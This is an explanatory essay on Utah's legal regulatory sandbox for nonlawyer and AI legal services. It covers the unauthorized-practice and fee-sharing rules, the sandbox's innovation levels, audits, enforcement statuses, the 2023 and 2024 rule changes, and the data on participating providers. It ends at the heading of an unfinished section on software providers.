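# Legal regulatory sandboxes as supervised real-world trials of AI services

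## Why nonlawyer legal help is restricted, and what a sandbox changes

A legal regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator waives named rules on law practice for the providers it admits, for a limited time and under supervision. A provider, which may be a company, law firm, nonprofit or software maker, can then serve real clients in ways the rules would otherwise forbid. In return, it reports data about its work and accepts that the regulator can stop it. The Utah Supreme Court opened the first such programme in the United States in August 2020 and has scheduled it to end in 2027. Regulators now face a choice about AI services that might help many people and hurt some. They can forbid such a service (long the default in American law), let it go on sale and deal with the harm afterwards, or admit it in supervised steps, as a sandbox does.

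### The two rules

Each American state sets its own rules for practising law, and Utah's constitution gives that power to the state Supreme Court. One rule prohibits the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), which means giving legal advice or services without a licence. The AI working group of a Utah Supreme Court (2026) committee on regulatory reform set out Utah's version in a draft report. People may always represent themselves, but only active members of the state bar in good standing may practise law, apart from licensed paralegals, who may take on some family, eviction and small debt matters. Practising law means representing another person's interests by advising, assisting or drafting documents in a way that applies legal principles to that person's situation. The word "person" includes companies, so the rule applies to a firm that sells software just as it does to an individual adviser.

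In Utah, the bar's staff enforce the prohibition on unlicensed practice. A state statute also imposes civil penalties, lets anyone harmed by unlicensed practice sue, and makes it a Class A misdemeanour. Prosecutions are uncommon nationwide, but the working group thought the risk of one was enough to deter investors and legal aid groups.

The case for the prohibition is that clients can seldom judge legal advice until it has failed them. Someone who gets a filing deadline wrong may lose a home before learning of the mistake. Licensing lets the state check advisers' competence beforehand and discipline them afterwards. The National Center for State Courts wants the rules loosened for AI, but it acknowledged in *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) that few AI legal tools had undergone rigorous study, and that people without lawyers were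 filing court papers with citations that the software had invented.

The other rule, Rule 5.4 of the professional conduct rules, protects lawyers' judgment from people who might profit by influencing it. It bars lawyers from sharing fees with nonlawyers and from practising in a for-profit firm if a nonlawyer owns any part of it, serves as a director or officer, or has a right to control the lawyers' professional judgment. The rule binds lawyers, not the outsiders who might finance them, so the penalty for breaking it is professional discipline under the court's authority.

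An investor who earns more when cases close quickly has a reason to push for quick settlements, even when they don't suit the client. In KSL's *Utah Supreme Court takes first step in legal service reform*, Cory Talbot, a member of the court's advisory committee on the conduct rules, gave the traditional argument that legal services "need to be independent" of other professions, though he expected outside ownership to make some services more effective. The worry persists among people who favour change. In an interim memo to the Utah Supreme Court (2026), the reform committee advised against abolishing Rule 5.4, a step Arizona has taken. It listed alternatives, including a 49% cap on nonlawyer ownership and an express ban on owners interfering with lawyers' judgment.

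The two rules block both obvious ways for a technology company to offer legal advice. If its software advises clients without a lawyer, the company risks a UPL action. If it hires lawyers to give the advice and keeps part of the fee, the lawyers risk discipline.

### Where information ends and advice begins

A tenant whose landlord sues to evict them can contest the case by filing an answer, the document in which a defendant responds to the claims and raises defences. Utah's rule lets nonlawyers publish legal forms, so a website may offer a blank answer form. The rule also permits general information and general recommendations about strategy, so the website may explain which defences tenants can raise and how each one works.

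Now suppose that the software asks the tenant when the landlord delivered the notice, whether the tenant paid the rent and whether the heating works. It uses the replies to pick the defence that fits and draft the answer. The software has now applied the law to one person's facts, and under the notes to the rule, law practice expressly includes selecting, drafting or completing legal documents for someone else. The tenant might have ended up with the same words by reading the general guide and filling in the blank form, but the law treats the two cases differently because of who matched the rule to the facts.

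Regulators have long argued over this line. Markovich (2026), a commentator on legal technology, traces the disputes from self-help books through LegalZoom, an online seller of legal documents, to generative AI. States also apply the line unevenly. Tax software takes a user's facts, applies legal principles to them and produces a document. The working group of the Utah Supreme Court committee observed that this would meet the definition of unauthorized practice of law (UPL) in some places, yet nobody proposes to shut such software down. A general chatbot does something similar when a tenant types in the details of a dispute and asks what to file.

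Tailored legal help carries a risk that general help does not, because a tenant who receives a finished draft has less reason to check whether the defence applies than one who had to choose it. NCSC's claim that the distinction between legal information and legal advice "simply no longer makes sense" therefore seems too strong. A better objection is that the distinction ignores quality. A program that picks the right defence nearly every time is exactly as unlawful as one that guesses. But a better line is hard to draw. The court had asked the Utah working group to identify which legal technology should count as law practice and which should not, and the group declined to do so activity by activity because the software was changing too fast.

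### The unmet need, and the charge of protectionism

Americans who cannot afford a lawyer are given one if they are accused of a crime, but generally not if they face eviction, debt collection or a custody dispute. The Legal Services Corporation, which Congress set up in 1974 to fund civil legal aid, uses the term "justice gap" for the difference between the civil legal help that poorer Americans need and what existing resources can supply. Its latest figure, repeated in *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs* (2026), is that low-income people get no help or too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems. The legal aid organizations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them.

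The 92% figure comes from a survey of about 5,000 adults for the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). A 2017 survey found 86%. The corporation uses the figure to support a request for roughly four times its present funding, which is a reason for some caution, but court records also show that many people go without a lawyer. In the Utah judicial district that contains Salt Lake County, at least one side never had a lawyer in 93% of the civil and family disputes that ended in 2018.

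It is less clear how much of the gap the two rules cause. In the 2022 survey, 46% of the people who had not sought legal help for a problem gave cost as a reason, and cheaper providers might reach many of them. More than half did not mention cost, and they would need something besides a lower price to seek help.

Critics say the rules do more for lawyers' incomes than for clients. Markovich (2025), writing from outside the profession's institutions, argued in *Scaling Justice* that regulators were putting lawyers' business model ahead of consumers. Critics inside those institutions include the Utah Work Group on Regulatory Reform, which was led by a justice of the state's highest court and a past president of the bar. Its report, *Narrowing the Access-to-Justice Gap by Reimagining Regulation* (2019), described the existing approach as "protectionistic" and its effects on access to justice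 as "catastrophic". The scholarship that the Utah committee's working group drew on in 2026 offers some support, finding that lawyers report UPL more often than consumers do.

The source of complaints is evidence of motive, but a rule that suits lawyers may still protect clients. Direct comparisons of quality would be better evidence of whether it does, but they are scarce. The work group cited a 2011 investigation in England, where the law does not restrict will-writing to lawyers. It found essentially the same error rate, about one in four, in wills by lawyers and wills by other providers, whether the wills were simple or complex. The British government later decided not to regulate will-writing. Wills are a narrow test because they involve no opponent or court deadline, and the error rate was high for unlicensed providers too. Still, the finding suggests that a licence guarantees less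 than the case for UPL rules assumes. Nobody could lawfully have made such a comparison in Utah, because the rules kept most alternatives to lawyers off the market.

### What a sandbox changes

The term "sandbox" comes from software development, where it means an isolated setting for running untested code. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority created the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 so that firms could try new financial products on real customers. Regulators in Singapore, Abu Dhabi, Australia, Canada and elsewhere set up their own. Arizona created a sandbox for financial technology in 2018, and Utah did the same in May 2019. According to the Utah Work Group on Regulatory Reform, no country had a legal services sandbox as of mid-2019, although the body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales had begun to waive some of its rules for pilots.

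A typical sandbox, as the work group described it, begins when the regulator announces which rules it is willing to relax and invites applications. An applicant explains what the product does, what good and harm it might cause, and how to measure both. If the regulator accepts the plan, it issues a letter promising not to enforce the named rules against that product. The firm then serves customers, usually for six months to two years, tells them that the service is part of a trial, and sends its data to the regulator. The regulator can cancel the letter at any point if the harm exceeds the level it has decided to accept. After the trial, the firm may continue, and the regulator may rewrite the rules for everyone.

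The applicant proposes the measures for judging its own service. This saves the regulator from having to understand every product in advance, but a firm will prefer measures on which it expects to do well.

Financial regulators had used sandboxes largely to find out which rules they could loosen. Utah's work group believed it already knew which rules were obstacles, but it did not know what would go wrong once they were removed. Because the legal market had been closed for so long, the group had no list of risks to start from. The sandbox would therefore be "as much for the development of the regulator" as for the services inside it.

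In April 2019 the group tested the idea on about 30 people from legal technology companies, law firms, investors and legal aid organizations. They liked it, and many said they would seriously consider applying. But they would not invest if permission lapsed when the trial ended, though they accepted that the regulator might withdraw it from a service that did harm. They did not want their prices, sales or performance figures made public, and some feared that a failure inside the sandbox would attract more attention than one outside it. These are reasonable concerns for a business, but keeping results private conflicts with the purpose of a trial, because outsiders can then learn little from it.

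### A ban, open release and a staged trial

A sandbox is one of three policies for nonlawyer legal help, along with a ban and open release. Under a ban, only licensed lawyers may provide the service. This prevents the harm that bad services would do but not the harm of having no help, and it yields no evidence about which is greater. Under open release, anyone may offer the service to the public without prior authorization, and the law deals with harm afterwards through complaints, lawsuits or enforcement. Help arrives sooner, but detecting problems depends on injured people noticing what went wrong and pursuing it. The Utah Supreme Court committee's working group doubted that people who could not afford a lawyer could afford to sue.

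A staged trial releases a service to real users in steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before. A sandbox is a staged trial, rather than just a way of issuing licences, only if the regulator gathers results and uses them to decide whether to widen, narrow or withdraw providers' permissions.

The three policies also need a common baseline. For nonlawyer advice on evictions, the 2019 work group proposed asking whether the risk of harm was greater than the harm tenants already suffer when they defend themselves alone. Most tenants do not have a competent lawyer, and almost any cheap service looks dangerous compared with one.

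Practice in the United States doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. On paper, the UPL rules amount to a ban, but regulators rarely enforce them against software, and companies have released AI tools to consumers without asking permission. A few states have begun to make that tolerance official through safe harbours, which shield a provider from UPL enforcement if it meets stated conditions. For AI legal help, then, the main alternative to a staged trial is open release rather than a ban, and a company that can already sell its product has little reason to volunteer for supervision.

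### How Utah came to try it

Utah's experiment began within the legal profession. According to the ABA Journal, a presentation by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had long argued for opening up legal services, set John Lund, then president of the state bar, and Justice Deno Himonas thinking about reform. The bar asked the Utah Supreme Court to study the question, and in late 2018 the court put Lund and Himonas in charge of a work group, which Hadfield joined. In August 2019 the group proposed a sandbox that would run for about two years. The court unanimously approved the group's report on 28 August, less than a week after receiving it, according to 2Civility's *Utah Supreme Court Approves Lawyer Regulatory Reform*. After public comment, the five justices voted unanimously in August 2020 to create the programme. "We cannot volunteer ourselves across the access-to-justice gap," Himonas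 said in a statement published by the legal news site LawNext. Standing Order No. 15 of the Utah Supreme Court (2020) took effect on 14 August for a two-year pilot, after which the court was to review the data and decide whether to continue. In May 2021, nine months in, the court extended the pilot to seven years to give the reforms time to take effect and researchers time to assess them, as Cornett and Bednarz (2025) explain in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*. Cornett and Bednarz work for IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that published the policy model on which Utah largely built its sandbox and is now the programme's main outside evaluator.

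## The rules of Utah's sandbox

The Utah Supreme Court set out the sandbox's basic rules in Standing Order No. 15, which it amended in 2021 and 2022. Utah licenses individual lawyers who meet set qualifications and lets them practise as they see fit within the conduct rules. In the sandbox, the court instead authorizes organizations, and it planned to judge them mainly by what happened to their clients. The Innovation Office, formally the Office of Legal Services Innovation, handles applications and data day to day. The volunteer Legal Services Innovation Committee reviews applications and recommends action, and the court decides who may enter.

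### Five principles and a missing number

In the amended order, the Utah Supreme Court gave the office a single objective, a legal market that is "well-developed, high-quality, innovative, affordable, and competitive", and five principles for pursuing it:

1. Regulation should respond to the risk to consumers, in proportion to the evidence of that risk.
2. The regulator should judge risk against the legal help that people can get now.
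3. The regulator should set "probabilistic thresholds for acceptable levels of harm".
4. Data from the legal market should support regulatory decisions whenever possible.
5. Regulation should work through market incentives, so that good conduct raises a provider's revenue or lowers its costs.

The second principle adopts the baseline the work group proposed in 2019. Suppose a program picks the wrong defence for 5% of tenants facing eviction, while 20% of tenants who defend themselves without help pick the wrong one. A regulator who compared the program with a good lawyer might ban it, but by Utah's standard it is an improvement. A regulator needs to know both percentages to apply that standard, but the order doesn't require anyone to measure how people fare without help.

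The court defined a harm threshold by how likely a client is to suffer a given harm and how severe that harm would be. It left the Innovation Office to set the level for each harm, and enforcement would generally begin when evidence showed harm above that level. For eviction software, a threshold might be that no more than one client in 50 loses a valid defence because of the program's mistake.

Utah does not appear to have set any such figure. Neither version of the order contains one, nor do the letters in which the court revised the sandbox in 2023 and 2024. Cornett and Bednarz, who analysed more than 100 documents about the programme, including three editions of the office's manual, report none. In the original order, the Utah Supreme Court planned to let providers leave the sandbox with a licence if they kept harm below the office's thresholds. The 2022 amendment replaced that test with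 a vaguer one, which requires a satisfactory compliance record and no "material consumer harm".

Any figure for the threshold chosen in 2020 would have been a guess, and the data was supposed to provide a better basis for one. After two years of data collection, the court dropped the threshold from the exit test instead of setting a figure. Without one, a provider cannot tell how many mistakes would end its trial, and outsiders cannot check whether the office treated two providers alike. The court openly accepted that some clients might be harmed without any enforcement action, and pointed out that they could still sue.

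### The three harms

The *Sandbox Complaint Form* from Utah's Office of Legal Services Innovation lists three kinds of harm that the sandbox regulates. A client may get an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fail to exercise legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy an unnecessary or inappropriate legal service. The office uses complaints to check on providers, and the committee can refer a case to another regulator. The office does not resolve the client's dispute or give advice.

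Utah adapted this list from a policy outline that Gillian Hadfield and Lucy Ricca wrote for IAALS in 2019. Cornett and Bednarz compared the two and found that Utah left out two of the outline's five harms: paying too much for a legal service, and having a legal problem but never turning to the legal market.

In 2023 the court told the state bar that its monthly data review looked for "disproportionate cost", so price was not ignored entirely. But a client whose only complaint is the bill has no regulated harm to report. Leaving out people who never seek help is easier to defend, because no provider causes their absence and there is nobody to discipline. Still, the sandbox existed largely to reach those people. Because the list of harms omitted their situation, the office looked for harm caused by services but had no matching measure of how much harm they prevented.

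Utah also changed the test for a bad result. In the 2019 outline, a client suffered harm if the result was worse than the next best alternative would have produced. Utah's wording requires only that the result be inaccurate or inappropriate. A tenant who loses with the help of faulty software, but would certainly have lost alone, has suffered a regulated harm in Utah but not under the outline. Utah keeps the comparison with existing help as a general principle but omits it from the definition that an investigator applies to a complaint.

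### From application to court order

A company might offer software that picks tenants' defences in eviction cases and drafts their answers, with no lawyer involved. Cornett and Bednarz describe the steps such a company would take to enter the sandbox as they stood in February 2025, after the court had revised them several times.

To enter the sandbox, the company must need a waiver of a rule on law practice, in this case the rule against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Firms owned entirely by lawyers and offering ordinary services are ineligible, as is any business in which a disbarred or suspended lawyer owns more than 10%. The company must also be nearly ready to launch and show that admission would let it reach Utahns underserved by the legal market.

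In its application, the company describes its owners and its service, lists the rules it wants waived and assesses the risk to its own clients. It pays $250 and consents to background and credit checks on everyone who controls or finances it. A provider without a lawyer must also name a specific, limited service, such as responding to an eviction notice, an example the Utah Supreme Court gave in 2023.

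Once the office finds the application complete, the committee discusses it at a monthly public meeting and votes on whether to recommend it. The committee may refuse if, for instance, the company could not supply the required data. The company can then fix the problem and reapply, or ask the committee to reconsider. *Utah Sup. Ct. R. Prof'l. Prac. 11-704*, which defines the committee's powers, lets an applicant that is refused again appeal to the Utah Supreme Court.

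If the committee votes in favour, the justices decide whether to authorize the service in full, in part or not at all. As of June 2024, they had never rejected an applicant the committee recommended.

A court order covers only the service the applicant described. When the Utah Supreme Court (2020) admitted 1Law, a provider that uses software in personal injury and other matters, it told the company to submit any change in its conditions to the office for assessment. The imaginary company would likewise need new permission to take on debt cases. But Cornett and Bednarz do not mention a new assessment when a provider replaces the software behind an approved service. This is a serious gap for an AI product, because a new model can make different mistakes from the one reviewers examined.

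### Innovation levels

How closely the office supervises a provider depends on its innovation level, which rises as lawyers' involvement falls.

| Innovation level | Who does the legal work | Data reports | Service quality audit | Closed services needed for a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Utah-licensed lawyers or paralegal practitioners, in a business that has nonlawyer owners or shares fees with nonlawyers | Every three months | Not required | 50 |
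| Moderate | Nonlawyers or software, with a Utah lawyer overseeing development and checking quality | Monthly | At the court's discretion | 100 |
| High | Nonlawyers or software, with little or no continuing involvement by a Utah lawyer | Monthly | Required after 20 to 30 closed files | 150 |

The sandbox launched in 2020 with four levels, which the office called levels of risk. The office later merged the bottom two and replaced "risk" with "innovation" because "risk" sounded negative. The levels still reflect presumed danger to clients, so the old name was more informative.

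The scale assumes, as the court said in 2023, that licensed lawyers are competent. The English findings on wills give reason to doubt that lawyer involvement tracks quality so closely. The scale also takes little account of pressure from owners. An investor-owned law firm, the main worry behind Rule 5.4, would fall at the low level and get the lightest supervision.

### Launch, reports and audit

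The eviction company is at the high level, so it starts with provisional authorization. It cannot serve anyone under this authorization and must update its status within 24 months. Providers at the low and moderate levels normally get full authorization at once, though they can ask for provisional status while they raise money or refine the service.

To move to full authorization, the company must pass a pre-launch assessment by two independent lawyers with relevant expertise, which costs $1,000 for each area of law. Two experienced housing lawyers can tell whether a draft answer is sound, but they are less able to find out how the software behaves when a tenant misunderstands a question or gives unusual facts. In August 2026, the AI working group of the Utah Supreme Court's reform committee noted in a draft report to the court that the sandbox's vetting had included no technology experts.

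The eviction company can now launch. The office trains it in data reporting. Before helping potential clients, the company must tell them that it operates in the sandbox. Superlegal, a real contract-review company, says in its notice that it is taking part in a Utah pilot for technology-based law practice, which may include AI. The notice also links to a page where clients can send the committee feedback. Every month, the eviction company reports each service it has provided, including the price and the legal outcome.

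The service quality audit comes after the company has closed 20 to 30 client files. Cornett and Bednarz set out the steps:

1. The company gathers 20 files and removes details that identify clients.
2. The office picks two auditors with the right expertise from a panel of Utah lawyers and trains them.
3. The office removes anything that identifies the company, so that the auditors do not know whose work they are judging.
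4. Each auditor reviews the files independently, using the office's quality protocol.
5. The office adds the findings to its assessment of the company's risk.

The company pays $2,000, all of which goes to the auditor. The blind, independent review is a strength because auditors see the work itself and don't have to rely on clients to notice mistakes. But a sample of 20 files is small. If the software made a serious mistake in 5% of cases, a random sample of that size would contain no serious mistakes about 36% of the time. Even an audit that found none could not rule out a true error rate of nearly 14% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 2% would take about 150 files without a serious error.

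An annual licence requires at least 12 months of satisfactory progress and a compliance review. A high-level provider also needs 150 closed services and a satisfactory audit, which does not have to cover all 150. A licensed company reports every six months instead of monthly, and its licence remains conditional on compliance and quality.

So far this path is hypothetical, since the only high-level provider that the court admitted never launched and later withdrew.

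### No way out except withdrawal or termination

A provider can withdraw from the sandbox at any time, and the regulator can terminate its authorization. An annual licence keeps a provider in the sandbox but expires when the pilot ends. Cornett and Bednarz found no pathway to a permanent licence for any provider, however good its record.

The court originally planned to let providers continue after the pilot. In its October 2020 order admitting a company called Firmly, the Utah Supreme Court (2020) referred to possible "permanent authorization" if the office verified the company's compliance and found no harm to consumers. In the first version of the standing order, the court also promised that providers in good standing, with little apparent risk of harm, would be able to continue. Under the 2022 amendment they "may" continue, and the court has sole discretion over whether any provider leaves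 the sandbox with a licence.

Prospective applicants warned in 2019 that such an arrangement would deter them, and the AI working group reported in 2026 that entrepreneurs and investors had found the shifting rules less and less attractive. The arrangement also weakens the sandbox as a staged trial, because a provider with excellent results can earn lighter reporting and ask to add services but cannot earn permission to continue after the experiment ends.

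### Enforcement

The Innovation Office gives every provider one of five colour-coded statuses. New providers start at green. Cornett and Bednarz's examples of what changes a provider's status come from the office's manual.

| Status | Examples of triggers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory (green) | No compliance problem or evidence of harm | None |
| Watch (blue) | Data up to 3 days late; no reply to the office for 15 days; suspected work outside the authorization | Services continue |
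| Warning (yellow) | Data up to 14 days late; no reply for 30 days; probable work outside the authorization | Services continue |
| Suspended (orange) | Data 15 or more days late; no reply for 60 days; confirmed work outside the authorization | All sandbox services stop until the provider resolves the problem |
| Terminated (red) | Chronic, multiple or severe problems | All sandbox services end, and the office reports the termination publicly |

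Harm to clients can also move a provider down the scale, but the office defined harm only with words such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe", while it set exact limits for late reports. Deadlines are easier to write than harm thresholds, and a regulator can't supervise a provider that stops sending data. Still, a company could work out exactly when a late report would get it suspended, but not how many mishandled eviction cases would.

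An investigation starts with a complaint, missing data or suspicious activity. Suppose a tenant complains that the eviction company's software left out a valid defence. The office moves the company to Watch and considers whether the complaint describes one of the three regulated harms and whether the harm is probable. If not, the office returns the company to green. If the harm is probable, the office asks the company for an explanation, moves it to Warning, gives it a chance to fix the problem and investigates further. If the office confirms the harm, it recommends a response to the committee, which may allow more time for a remedy or suspend or terminate the authorization. The company can appeal or apply for reinstatement.

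The software can keep serving tenants throughout the Watch and Warning stages. This protects a provider from losing its business over an unfounded complaint. But a software fault can affect every client with similar facts, so delay may do more harm than it would with one careless adviser. Neither the statuses nor the published steps distinguish software faults from an adviser's mistakes.

The process also depends on somebody noticing a problem. The court gave the office power to look for problems itself through anonymous testing, product walkthroughs and "secret shopper" exercises, in which a tester poses as a client. Cornett and Bednarz do not include any of these in the routine steps they describe. Testing software this way would have taken little work, since a tester could enter invented cases with known answers and repeat them after each update.

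### The changes of March 2023

By early 2023 the Utah Supreme Court considered the results promising. Few clients had complained, and the first audits had been positive. The court nevertheless announced a long list of changes in a letter to the state bar on 28 March. It had consulted the bar's leaders, legislators, Arizona's supreme court and others, and it used much of the letter to answer their criticisms.

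One concern was the sandbox's cost, about $384,000 a year. Its start-up grants had covered only the first years, and some lawyers objected to supporting it through their licence fees. The court moved day-to-day operations to the bar, which would pay for a full-time director. It also introduced fees for providers because lawyers already pay for their own regulation. Besides application and audit charges, a licensed provider would pay $250 a year plus 0.5% of its sandbox revenue.

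The court estimated that the fees would raise about $25,000 in their first year, roughly a fifteenth of the existing cost, although it expected the cost to fall. In February 2025 the court replaced the revenue-based charge with a flat $5,000 a year. Any provider earning less than $950,000 from its sandbox services pays more under the flat fee, so the change is hardest on small providers.

Bar leaders also wanted the sandbox to admit only providers that improved access to justice in Utah. The court kept its broader view that people of all incomes have unmet legal needs, but it agreed to narrow entry. From July 2023, new applicants had to show that admission would let them reach underserved consumers, for example by cutting prices, making services easier to use or developing a new service model. Using outside investment only to advertise existing services more would not qualify.

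The letter also introduced background checks and a pre-launch assessment. Critics worried that the office could not keep out "bad actors", and the court conceded that the office could not verify what applicants disclosed about themselves. The letter also required owners and financiers to accept duties of loyalty, confidentiality, diligence and candour to clients, and to promise not to interfere with lawyers' judgment. Arizona requires nonlawyer-owned firms to appoint a compliance attorney, but according to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), Utah's sandbox never had such a requirement.

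These checks moved the sandbox partway back towards ordinary licensing. The court's account of the data gave little reason to tighten entry, so the changes were based more on critics' fears than on harm found in the trial. The reform committee's group on Rule 5.4 later judged the vetting excessive, and its section of the February 2026 interim memo to the Utah Supreme Court advises against extensive up-front vetting in whatever replaces the sandbox.

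The court acknowledged that it had "very little data" on whether clients benefited, and some critics thought a complaint link on a website was too passive a way to detect harm. Every provider would now have to survey its clients, asking how likely they were to recommend the service and "How did you benefit from using this legal service?" The court kept the survey short, hoping to get more replies. The second question is a poor way to find out whether clients benefited, because its wording presupposes that they did.

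### The changes of September 2024

Eighteen months later, in a letter to the committee on 5 September 2024, the court raised different complaints, about providers already in the sandbox. It wrote that low-innovation providers were using a disproportionate share of the office's resources. Some nonlawyer-owned businesses appeared to be presenting their admission as the court's endorsement, or using it to get into restricted advertising markets. Many seemed to believe that admission let them offer the services of lawyers not licensed in Utah, and a sizeable group had no meaningful presence in the state. The data team also reported that the variety of providers made data hard to collect and analyse.

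The court responded by tightening the entry requirements. A provider now had to reach underserved consumers in Utah, and its effect there had to be substantial relative to its overall business. A small local provider could qualify with a modest number of clients, while a national company expecting only a few Utah customers could not. Unlike the 2023 requirement, the new rule also applied to providers already in the sandbox. The court also discontinued the badge that providers had displayed on their websites and told them to post a prominent request for complaints or feedback instead.

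For-profit companies offering mainly immigration services could no longer enter the sandbox. The court adopted the committee's view that they offered little useful innovation and posed "an outsized risk of consumer harm", but the letter gives no figures for that risk. The decision may well have been right, since a bad immigration filing can have serious consequences. Without a threshold or a published comparison, though, readers cannot tell how much the sandbox's results influenced the decision.

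The same letter lifted the holds on new applications and audits. The court called audits of moderate- and high-level providers "the most valuable source of information on consumer harm". It also dropped an earlier plan to use volunteer auditors, because providers' fees already covered the cost of paid auditors.

Existing providers that failed the new test had to leave the sandbox, but some received better terms than any successful provider had. If removal would expose a firm's lawyers to discipline for sharing ownership or fees with nonlawyers, the court was willing to let them keep their existing arrangement. The exemption covered only that business and its current structure, and other lawyers could not take it over. The letter gives no end date, so the exemption is the closest the sandbox has come to granting lasting permission, and firms did not have to show that their services were safe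 or useful to get it.

The court expected the new test to "vastly reduce" the number of providers. At the time, three-quarters of them were low-innovation businesses that departed from the ordinary rules only through nonlawyer ownership or fee-sharing. The court wanted the office to focus on services in which nonlawyers or software did the legal work.

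## Who took part in Utah

By October 2020, two months after the sandbox opened, 31 organizations had applied and the court had authorized 11. Cornett and Bednarz used the Innovation Office's monthly activity reports to trace the later growth up to January 2024.

| Month | Applications to date | Authorized providers | Low innovation | Moderate innovation | High innovation | Had reported data at least once |
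|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 31 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2021 | 50 | 30 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| July 2022 | 79 | 42 | 28 | 13 | 1 | 26 |
| February 2023 | 105 | 49 | 37 | 11 | 1 | 31 |
| January 2024 | 105 | 51 | 37 | 14 | 0 | 33 |

Almost all the sandbox's growth after mid-2021 came from low-innovation providers, which needed a waiver only for nonlawyer ownership or fee-sharing. Between July 2021 and January 2024, the sandbox gained 21 of these providers and one moderate-innovation provider. IAALS lists entrepreneurs' appetite for new ways of delivering legal services among the assumptions behind the sandbox, but businesses showed much more interest in outside ownership than in replacing lawyers.

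Authorization did not always lead to a working service. Only 33 of the 51 providers had reported data by January 2024. Most of the other 18 had probably not served anyone, because in Cornett and Bednarz's figures for July 2021, December 2021 and July 2022, the number of providers that had reported data matched the number offering services. According to the January 2024 activity report, cited in Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules*, six providers had withdrawn after authorization and the regulator had suspended or terminated two.

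The 2022 edition of *Legal Innovation After Reform*, a Stanford study of Utah and Arizona, sorted providers into five types: law firms taking on nonlawyer owners or investors, companies already in the legal business, companies from other industries adding legal services, platforms that match clients with lawyers, and organizations that use nonlawyers or technology to practise law. Only the fifth type tests legal advice given by someone other than a lawyer. The first 16 names on the Utah Supreme Court's page, *Supreme Court's Office of Legal Services Innovation*, include a bankruptcy law firm, the online legal company Rocket Lawyer, and a joint entry for Sudbury Consulting and Code for America, a nonprofit that builds software for public services.

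Nonprofits ran some of the clearest tests of that kind. In May 2021, according to LawNext's *Utah Sandbox OKs Two Programs Enabling Non-Lawyers to Give Legal Advice* (2021), the sandbox approved two programmes in which trained nonlawyers would advise people about medical debt. Utah has nearly 22,000 medical-debt lawsuits a year, a third of all its debt-collection cases, and traditional legal services were not equipped to help with them. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that, of the two states, only Utah had nonprofit providers in its sandbox focused on low-income people.

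### What the providers did

The sandbox looks much less conventional when measured by services instead of providers. The total number of services delivered rose from 612 in February 2021 to 76,216 in January 2024. Moderate-innovation providers made up a little over a quarter of the authorized providers but delivered 43,900 of those services, or 58%.

But most of those services still came from lawyers. Providers also had to report who delivered each service. According to Cornett and Bednarz, lawyers, their employees, or software that completed documents with a lawyer involved delivered 60,284 services, or about 79% of the total. Other software and human nonlawyers, also with a lawyer involved, delivered 13,932. (The two figures add up to 2,000 less than the published total.) Even if moderate-innovation providers delivered all 13,932, those services would make up less than a third of that group's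 work.

The two counts differ because the office rated each provider as a whole rather than rating each of its services. 1Law, for example, had permission to use nonlawyer staff and software as well as lawyers working for a nonlawyer-owned business. The office rated the whole company moderate, so a client who spoke only to its lawyers would still count as receiving a moderate-innovation service.

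Nonlawyers and software provided about 7% of all services to date at the end of 2021 and 18% in January 2024. The published categories make it impossible to work out how much of this was software, because one combined document software with lawyers and the other combined advice-giving software with human advisers. This was an unfortunate choice for a programme that hoped to learn about legal technology, since providers could have filled in a separate line for software with almost no effort.

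The subject matter also changed. End-of-life planning, which includes wills, ranked first in 15 of the first 18 months with data. Business matters took first place in August 2022 and kept it. Military matters and immigration both entered the ranking in September 2022, with military matters in second place. Immigration rose to third in October, and by August 2023 it was second and military matters were third. Over the same period, family matters fell from third to sixth, and financial matters fell from fourth to seventh or out of the ranking. Housing dropped out in September 2022.

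The activity reports ranked only the top five to seven subjects and did not give each one's share, so providers may have handled as many housing cases as before while other work grew. Military services appeared in the rankings suddenly, which suggests either that one or two busy new providers had joined or that the office had changed how it sorted cases. The total for moderate-innovation providers rose from 10,620 to 19,005 between July and December 2022, which is consistent with the first explanation. Still, Utahns most often went without a lawyer in eviction, debt and custody disputes, and all three belonged to subjects that were falling in the rankings.

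### From 51 providers to about six

In September 2024 the court required providers to reach underserved Utahns, which quickly emptied the low level. ABA Journal's *Nearly 30 legal entities may leave Utah's regulatory sandbox program*, citing Reuters, reported that at least 27 were likely to leave. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Ricca and Knowlton, 2025), a follow-up to the 2022 study, counted 11 providers by 30 April 2025, down from 39 in 2022. The drop mostly reflects a change in who was eligible rather than the quality of the services.

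Many of the businesses that left kept their nonlawyer owners. When the court closed the part of the sandbox for businesses that needed only a change in ownership rules, about 19 of them received waivers of Rule 5.4. These waivers are less durable than the 2024 letter implied, since they end with the sandbox on 14 August 2027 unless the business persuades the court to extend them, according to the reform committee's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026). The office knows who holds the waivers but cannot tell which are still in use. A business that had been sending data quarterly could therefore continue under much the same ownership with very little oversight.

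Admission became much harder for new applicants after the 2024 changes. The May 2026 minutes of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform (2026) report a refusal rate of roughly 90% since then. In January 2024, by contrast, the number of authorized providers was nearly half the number of applications ever received.

The Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form*, which is undated, lists seven current providers:

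- 1Law and Superlegal/Lawgeex, which use software
- Rasa Legal, which uses both software and trained nonlawyers to clear criminal records
- Community Justice Advocates of Utah and a Utah State University institute, which train nonlawyers to give free legal help on specific subjects
- Pearson Butler and Elysium Legal, which the reform committee treats as a pair and groups with Rasa as users of nonlawyer advisers

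Rasa has since left, which would leave six providers from the list in late 2026, though the true number may differ slightly. In February the committee also included Innovation for Justice, a university partnership that trains nonlawyers, among current sandbox providers, but the Bar's list omits it. The court got the mix it wanted, since the traditional firms with outside investors have gone, but it now has very few providers to learn from.

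### The software providers

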